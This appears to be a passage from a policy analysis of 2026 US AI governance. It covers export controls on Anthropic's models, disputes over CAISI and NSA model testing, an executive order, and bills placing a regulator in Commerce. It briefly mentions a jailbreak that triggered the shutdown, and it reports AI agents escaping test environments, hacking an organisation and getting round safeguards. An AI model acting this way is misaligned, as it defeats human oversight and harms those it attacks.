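2. An export doesn't have to cross a border. Under a principle known as a "deemed export", giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it.
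3. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
4. Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from everyone else among its customers, so it turned both models off for all of them.

Commerce's use of export controls led Anthropic to cut off Americans, although Commerce had not told it to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that both models were offline by late that evening.

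Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened access to Mythos 5, which raised fears at the White House that China could use the model.

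Export law was not well suited to dealing with a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy can. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' citizenship, Americans could have kept using Fable even though the jailbreak still worked. The directive makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about China.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would therefore halt new releases across the industry.

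This is a strong argument if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little to check its description against. Fable's restrictions were also unusually important because the underlying model was one Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, which gave officials reason to be more cautious than usual.

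### Who made the decision

The Commerce Department issued the directive, but the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*: former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several unnamed business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence.

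Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for more industry-friendly demands, closer to what Sacks wanted. Transformer doesn't report which of these people had originally favoured the controls, so they can't reliably be divided into supporters and opponents of the shutdown.

CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that knew the most about frontier models, had little effect on the outcome. It seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Afterwards, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But nobody in the government had to follow CAISI's findings, and the White House had already begun to sideline it.

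The safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their new models list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that aren't listed, because companies decide what goes into these documents and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

The episode reduced the value to developers of cooperating with CAISI. In 2025 OpenAI had asked for a single "front door" to the government, and Commerce had promised the industry something similar. Anthropic tested Fable with the government before release, but Commerce issued the company an order within days of the launch.

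The public evidence about June 12 is uneven. Anthropic's statement establishes when the directive arrived, whom it covered and how the company responded. A US official confirmed that Commerce had issued it. Accounts of Amazon's part and the manoeuvring inside the White House come largely from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to take credit for restoring access or to blame a colleague for cutting it off.

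Commerce eventually let the models return. Gold reports that the dispute was resolved and the models were widely released, but neither Gold nor Transformer says what, if anything, Anthropic agreed to in exchange.

Talks with the administration, not a court ruling, ended this dispute. A lawsuit would probably have been a poor choice. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the main laws Anthropic used against the Pentagon in San Francisco. Even in that case, the company waited 17 days for its first injunction, a long time to keep a new product off the market. Two powerful officials at the White House and the Treasury were also pushing for a settlement.

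### The request to OpenAI

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that this approach wasn't sustainable. According to Transformer, the administration delayed the model before approving it, and CAISI was again only peripherally involved in the decision.

Neither Transformer nor Gold identifies a law behind the request. The White House has few formal powers over companies, but it apparently delayed a major product by asking. OpenAI may have feared a directive like the one Anthropic received, or wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer. The published accounts don't establish whether the request came before or after June 12.

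The administration may have treated the two companies differently because Fable was already public and stopping it quickly took a binding order, while OpenAI could still hold back GPT-5.6. Officials may also have trusted OpenAI more, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The evidence fits both explanations.

### Was Commerce chosen for its likely decision?

Export controls were almost the only power available on June 12. The supply-chain laws apply to what the government buys, so they would not have affected Fable's ordinary customers. The Federal Trade Commission usually investigates before it acts, and the June order had created only a voluntary review. BIS could impose binding restrictions on a company the same afternoon. For officials who wanted Fable offline by the weekend, the only obvious alternative was to ask the company to take it down.

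It is also doubtful that anyone picked Commerce because its staff would be strict. If Transformer is right, people outside the department had largely made the decision already, and Commerce supplied the legal authority. The officials who later wanted the models back put pressure on the same department and didn't try to move the issue to another venue, so the episode doesn't meet the fourth condition for venue shopping.

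Anthropic did express a preference about venues. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such process existed, and only Congress could create one.

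## April to November 2026: whether Commerce, the NSA or the White House tests frontier models

While the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were using their powers against Anthropic, officials were fighting over who should test frontier models before release. In April 2026 CAISI was the government's main tester, working under voluntary agreements with developers. By November, without any new law from Congress, President Trump had given the NSA the main say over which models deserved special attention, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and some CAISI officials were reporting informally to the White House.

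### A director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as head of CAISI on Monday, April 20, and had lost the job by Thursday. According to Washington Post reporting quoted by Slashdot (2026), the White House removed him because officials were uneasy about his time at Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Some senior White House figures hadn't known in advance that Commerce had picked him.

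Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a gentler account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when Commerce chose the scientist Chris Fall instead. The two accounts differ mainly on who made the decision. Both may be partly right, since Commerce had the authority to make the appointment but could hardly have ignored a White House objection. Either way, CAISI lost a director with recent experience at two frontier developers.

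### The May agreements and the order Trump didn't sign

By late April, the National Cyber Director's office was meeting with technology companies and trade groups about Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to make the Pentagon test any model used by federal, state or local government. CAISI and the intelligence agencies were already possible testers.

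CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reports that Commerce had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI therefore had current agreements with five leading American developers, but not with Meta.

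That announcement was deleted a few days later at the White House's request, people familiar with the episode told Gold. The White House had said the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. It also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The ban on meetings probably hurt CAISI more than the deletion did, because it kept the office from defending its role to other agencies.

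The White House shared a draft of the order with companies on May 19 and invited several of their leaders to watch Trump sign it two days later. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

David Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier in the year for an advisory council, had reportedly phoned the president. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires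 convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, says Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role. A more mundane explanation was that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies.

Sacks seems to have objected to any formal government review process, whichever agency ran it. Others in the industry objected to the choice of agency. One asked Axios why the Treasury would lead work on software vulnerabilities when CISA and NIST normally did it and the Treasury had no obvious expertise.

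The industry was also divided. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A White House official told The Daily Beast that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought it didn't go far enough, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was trying to find a version everyone could accept (*Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*). Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to Trump in favour of mandatory testing.

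### What Executive Order 14409 gives each agency

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, divides the work as follows. (Formally, the NSA and CISA act through their parent departments.)

| Body | Defending computer systems | Testing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws | Shares the lead on a testing process and a voluntary framework |
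| NSA | Advises on the clearinghouse | Shares the lead; its director makes the "covered frontier model" determination |
| CISA | Issues binding security directives to civilian agencies; advises on the clearinghouse | Shares the lead; its director advises on the determination |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the directives and the clearinghouse | Advises on the process, the framework and the determination |
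| Commerce | No task | Advises on the process and the framework, through the director of NIST |

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It also leaves Commerce off the list of those the NSA director must consult about covered models, although Commerce staff had tested more of them than anyone else in the government. A department spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

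A "covered frontier model" is one whose ability to carry out cyberattacks or other advanced cyber work passes a threshold. The order doesn't specify the threshold, but directs the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests with secret contents, and use it to determine one. The Romney group's 2024 bill relied on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which a developer can calculate in advance. Under the order, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

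Under the wording, the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding which models pass it. Defense One (2026) interprets the phrase as covering decisions on particular systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA could then catch the agency's mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors.

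The threshold also wouldn't cover a model that was dangerously good at helping someone make a biological weapon but only ordinary at hacking. CAISI's 2025 instructions include biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
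3. Work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so they don't limit the total wait before a public launch, since partners might have the model for a week or for six months. The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, and a bank that gets Mythos early can fix its systems while a competitor waits for access.

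The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This statement applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order does not ban licensing outright. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic an export-control directive ten days later without breaching the order's text.

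Trump attached no new money to any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also describes a June 5 national security memorandum in which Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing. As the Service describes it, the memorandum doesn't give Commerce a role in this work.

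### What changed between the draft and the order

The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the final order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which the final order cut to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The draft also had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST, while the final order names the commerce secretary, acting through that director.

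The other important provisions were nearly the same in both versions. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led in each, the NSA director had the same authority, and the draft already contained the clause on mandatory licensing. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight.

The shorter window would still have helped developers and whichever agency had to do the testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would have been under review at any one time if each review took 90 days, compared with about two if each took 30. But the phone calls didn't move the testing to a different agency, or keep it with CAISI.

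### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI could keep testing and share its findings within the government. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

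The instruction reportedly came from growing worry that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for withholding the details of some tests, since a report listing exactly which attacks a model can carry out is useful to attackers. But that is a weak reason to withhold a finding that, say, a Chinese model is easy to hijack.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made much the same point in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) cited CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd thought such reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the two organisations work together, with CAISI publishing as much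 as possible. On June 25, a House committee had advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

Commerce as a whole wasn't losing influence, because Secretary Howard Lutnick's standing rose while the department's testing office was losing its public role. After the export-control directive, a senior administration official told Axios that Lutnick was "doing a great job", and Lutnick joined Trump at the G7 summit to discuss access to advanced models.

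### The case for each tester

Supporters of NSA testing point out that the agency's staff can compare a model's hacking skills with methods that real spies use, and that it can handle tests involving classified information. Gold reports that some officials wanted to send testing through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others thought the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing. A developer may find it hard to fix a weakness if its engineers aren't allowed to hear the details.

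The argument from classified knowledge can also support testing by CAISI rather than the NSA. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that the government should make fuller use of CAISI because only the government can properly test whether models know classified information and might leak it. President Biden had divided the work in a similar way in 2024.

CAISI's supporters point to its technical staff and its agreements with developers. It also had a record of public reports, which let outside researchers check its work and build on it. Its main weakness is its small staff of about 30, which may limit how many models it can examine properly in a month.

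The White House has no comparable testing staff, so the case for moving CAISI closer to it is about coordination and influence. Officials who report to the president's advisers may get quicker decisions or more money. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office to coordinate the government's work on cyber risks, but Frazier (2026) questioned in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* whether the office had the tools to do so for AI.

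Political appointees might soften or bury an inconvenient finding. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI. The cancelled ceremony in May is a good example of this openness. A few phone calls could presumably stop a test report if they can stop an executive order.

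Companies mostly preferred CAISI. According to Gold, much of the industry saw it as the natural point of contact, especially for testing and standards. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June, but the company had reportedly supported the May draft, so it was willing to accept a process led by other agencies. None of these accounts mentions a developer asking for the NSA to take over.

Neither CAISI nor the NSA could stop a company from releasing a model under the order, because the whole framework was voluntary. Developers still had reasons to prefer CAISI. They knew its staff and had negotiated the terms, and they may have feared that a security agency's advice would be harder to turn down. They may also have expected milder verdicts from CAISI, but no company has said so in public.

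### From the unpublished framework to the Super Intelligence Force

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. According to Gold, even the companies it was meant for were unsure which kinds of model it covered. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Someone in the industry had raised the last of these concerns about the draft in May. The answer matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

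CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* describes Cairncross's approach as involving no new rules, while Conner, a critic, calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Which description is accurate probably depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The public can't check this because it hasn't seen the framework document.

CAISI kept some part in the process even though the order doesn't mention it. Reuters reported in October that CAISI plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

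In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents soon afterwards. Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies in late September and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply.

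On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) notes that this put Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual job for the head of the intelligence agencies. In May, Commerce officials had resisted a proposal for a testing centre under the director's office. By October the centre had not been built, but the director had authority across AI policy.

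A week after that, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said instead that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left. The White House official had an interest in presenting the move as a fix, and the Commerce official in presenting it as Lutnick's own idea.

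On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios about tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, got round safeguards or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators wanted CAISI to have the budget and expertise to keep pace with new models, and to test them independently alongside the Energy Department's laboratories and qualified private testers.

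Cantwell and Rounds didn't address their letter to Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Budd had sent him only a copy. All three senators evidently thought White House officials were making the decisions about CAISI.

On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew about the discussions (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought the change could raise the centre's profile. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISI.

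The arrangement is hard to challenge because it is informal. A formal transfer would normally leave an order or a budget request that members of Congress could question, but staff can start answering to someone else without any document. The arrangement may also have brought CAISI closer to the intelligence agencies. Clayton, the intelligence chief, took temporary charge of the National Cyber Director's office in November, and so became one of the two people supervising the three officials if the October plan went ahead.

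### What happened to CAISI's output and staff

| Measure | Up to early June 2026 | From then until November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluations | Two American models in 2024; at least two reports on DeepSeek models | At least one Chinese model, in July, with the British institute |
| Agreements with developers | Five, after the May announcement | No reported withdrawals |
| Leadership | Burns for four days, then Fall | Fall until July; then an acting director |
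| Annual budget | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million, or "less than $15 million" |
| Staff | Not reported for this period | About 30 |

The July report shows that the halt wasn't absolute, at least at first. CAISI had published only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May, so people outside the government lost less than it might seem. But those few reports were nearly all they had for judging the quality of the testing. It is now very difficult to tell whether CAISI's work has improved or declined since June.

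Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs sixteen weeks later.

The contest over testing may have made the post harder to fill. One policy expert told Gold that the job needs someone technical, politically shrewd and well known enough to attract good staff. A person like that has other options and would probably hesitate to run an office whose authority might move elsewhere in government. But the vacancy could have other causes, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* doesn't link Fall's departure to the dispute.

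### How much smaller is CAISI than its British counterpart?

The Associated Press reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, which is consistent with Gold's figure of less than $15 million. Gold may have used a rounder number or included money from elsewhere in NIST.

The Associated Press also says CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. If CAISI had $15 million, the British budget would be a little over five times as large. The £100 million that Britain committed in 2023 was starting money for a programme, not a yearly budget. At $1.30 to the pound, it would cover about 20 months of spending at $80 million a year.

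Gold reports that the British institute has three times CAISI's staff, or about 90 people. That would give it roughly $890,000 per employee, compared with $330,000 to $500,000 at CAISI. The difference might pay for computing power, outside research or higher salaries, but the available figures don't show which.

People in the industry widely regard the British institute as the world leader in testing AI, though most frontier models come from American companies. This weakens the argument that CAISI lost ground because a civilian office is the wrong institution to test AI. Washington never gave CAISI resources on the British scale, so nobody knows how well a properly funded version would have done. CAISI was also easy to push aside because, with 30 staff and no founding law, it had few ways to resist an instruction from the White House.

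### Did the cyber image bring in the security agencies?

In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a new image of an issue can attract new institutions. Officials who already want control of an issue can also promote the image that suits them. Either process would end with AI seen as a cyber weapon and the NSA deciding which models are dangerous, so the order of events is the best way to tell which one occurred.

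The sequence of events mostly supports the idea that the image came first. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, and the National Cyber Director's office was consulting companies about it within weeks. The Washington Post, quoted by MEXC, describes the proposal for an intelligence testing centre as a response to Mythos. Anthropic had no obvious wish to hand its models to the spy agencies, and the danger was real enough that officials didn't need to invent it. The Cyber Director's office also proposed putting the new centre under the intelligence director rather than itself, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to expand its own authority.

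Officials' earlier decisions had already made the NSA a more likely choice. The NSA had been responsible for classified cyber tests since 2024, and in 2025 Commerce itself recast CAISI's work as national security. The June order then made cyber capability the only test of whether a model was covered, although officials were reportedly worried about biological weapons too. That definition made it almost certain that the NSA would be the judge. A broader one would have given more weight to agencies with expertise in biology, and probably to CAISI.

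Policy images and officials therefore seem to have reinforced each other, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, and Mythos seems to have given the process a strong push. This judgement would change if memos from before April showed that security officials were already asking for control of testing, but no such memos have become public.

Bessent's influence is a better explanation than the cyber image for why the Treasury got to lead the work on software flaws. The cyber image would have pointed to CISA or NIST. Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles was receptive to his concerns.

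The summer's incidents are even harder to explain with a theory based on images. They made AI look like something its own developers couldn't control, which is a different worry from hackers misusing it. Cantwell and Rounds responded by asking for a stronger CAISI, more work for the national laboratories and independent testers, while Trump asked the companies to police themselves and put the intelligence director in charge.

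## June to December 2026: where bills in Congress would place an AI regulator

While White House officials were deciding who would test frontier models, members of Congress were drafting legislation, which could outlast an executive order. Between June and early December 2026, they produced six bills or drafts for a federal office to oversee frontier AI, and all six put it in the Commerce Department. The sponsors disagreed much more about the office's powers, its budget and whether to preempt state laws.

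### From a testing centre to a regulator

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They published it for comment without introducing it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill displacing state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support it.

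The draft would have written CAISI into law and let it license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Large developers would have had to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

Obernolte also had a smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would keep CAISI much as it is. The House Science Committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), gives CAISI no power to regulate, and companies would still choose whether to let it test their models.

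On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more sponsors from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower successor to their June draft. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and doesn't mention CAISI.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | A centre inside NIST | CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | A new under secretary in Commerce |
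| Leadership | Director appointed by the commerce secretary | Director appointed by the commerce secretary | Under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary |
| Powers | Voluntary testing | Licenses auditors; can't stop a release | Writes rules and licenses auditors; the secretary can suspend a model |
| Funding | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum; limited fees |
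| Company duties | None | Publish a safety plan, hire a licensed auditor, report serious incidents | Similar, with more duties for larger developers |
| State law | No preemption | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Latest status | Passed committee June 25 | Never introduced | In committee since July 23 |

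The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety plan and pay for an annual audit. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to keep a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records at any time.

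The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that the June draft lacked. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

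Three more proposals followed late in the year. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by the same service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

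| | FRONTIER Act, November revision | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | An Office of AI Security in Commerce | A regulator in Commerce | A regulator in Commerce |
| Main powers | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones; no binding federal safety standards | Approve advanced models before release | Block models; require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Company duties | Take part in the evaluation system | Obtain approval before release | Host government evaluators; accept liability for unintended harm to third parties |
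| Latest status | Summary published November 19 | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

Over six months, then, the proposals went from voluntary tests to a licence in all but name, and the department stayed the same.

### Why the sponsors settled on Commerce

Commerce had a head start over other departments because it already employed CAISI's testers, held the agreements with developers and ran the export controls that had taken Anthropic's models offline in June. A sponsor who chose another department would have had to move the testers there or do without them.

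Lawmakers also reused old text. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the draft's CAISI provisions to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a long-standing bipartisan bill under which the commerce secretary would appoint the director. Members who had already accepted that arrangement had little reason to reconsider it while they were arguing about state laws.

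Committee boundaries may also have mattered. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which received the FRONTIER Act. If a bill had put the regulator in the Pentagon or the State Department, its sponsors would normally have had to share control of it with the Armed Services or Foreign Affairs committees. This is only an inference, and it doesn't explain why the sponsors passed over the Energy Department, since the Science Committee also oversees much of that department's research.

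The main argument against Commerce, which Transformer repeats and which also applied to the Romney group's 2024 bill, is that the department's mission is to promote economic growth. That mission would matter more under the FRONTIER Act than under a plain safety standard, because the act treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. Someone who puts its benefits at $2 billion would accept that risk, while someone who counts only $500 million of those benefits would not. Private auditors would apply the standard, but the under secretary would approve their methods.

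The Pentagon and the Energy Department share Commerce's conflict, since they have their own stakes in AI. An independent agency would avoid these particular conflicts, but none of the six proposals creates one.

### The case for Energy, War, State or CISA

Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that members had discussed moving CAISI to the Departments of Energy, War (the Pentagon) or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War understands military uses of AI, and State has diplomatic experience, which would help if the United States wanted other countries to adopt similar rules.

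The AI Security and Innovation Act includes very little of this. Under the committee's text, the commerce secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST but doesn't have to, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would consider moving the centre to another part of Commerce or to a new agency within the department, but not to Energy, War or State. If those departments were included, the commerce secretary would be deciding whether to hold a study that might lead to Commerce losing the centre.

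Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had welcomed CAISI's renaming in 2025, made a separate case for CISA in August. It wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside 16 existing sectors such as energy and financial services, and to put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. The group defines the sector broadly, to include chips and data centres as well as models. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the designation can bring companies free security software, help with incidents and tailored threat intelligence.

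Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, argued that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that spread from one industry to another. An attack on a widely used model could disrupt banks, power companies and government offices at the same time. Those reasons would hold whatever CISA later decided about any particular company, so the choice of CISA looks like one based on expertise. It also needn't compete with the bills, since CISA could help protect a data centre while Commerce decided whether the model inside it was safe to release.

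But CISA is in a weak position to take on the work. The White House left the agency out of its AI task force, and political objections to CISA helped delay a long-term renewal of the law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. Matt Hayden, a former assistant homeland security secretary, told Johnson that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war.

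### What companies and safety groups objected to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear to have said little in public about where these bills would put the regulator. All but Meta had supported a role for Commerce or its safety institute in 2025, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026, but those statements mostly concerned voluntary testing. A company that likes working with CAISI's engineers might feel differently about Commerce if the department could suspend a model. Lobbying disclosures don't record positions, so they can't show where the companies want the regulator to be.

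The published industry criticism is about the regulator's powers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Companies could raise the same objections if the auditors reported to the Department of Energy or to a new agency.

Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption of state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the June draft was the best federal framework so far but would be harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus but opposed its preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the preemption a "non-starter". The sponsors could not resolve any of these objections by picking another department.

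The June draft would have overridden the frontier safety laws in California and New York, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law, on watermarking. Transformer concluded that this breadth left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress, because most Democrats wanted a narrower provision.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and changed the office and the auditing rules at the same time, so the response is a rough test of what advocates cared about. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, had been worried by the first draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Purser credited the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions, and didn't mention the new under secretary. An auditing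 group has reason to like mandatory audits, but its change of mind still suggests that the choice of agency wasn't the main obstacle to its support.

It is also unclear whether the narrower preemption would cover state laws already in force. Trahan's summary describes it as a ban on "new" state obligations but lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would lose a role in writing the rules but gain one in enforcing them, because their attorneys general could still ask to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties under the federal rules.

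### How design can change decisions inside one department

Two offices within the Commerce Department can treat a company very differently, so the bills' provisions on appointments, money, orders and publication would probably affect developers more than the choice of Commerce.

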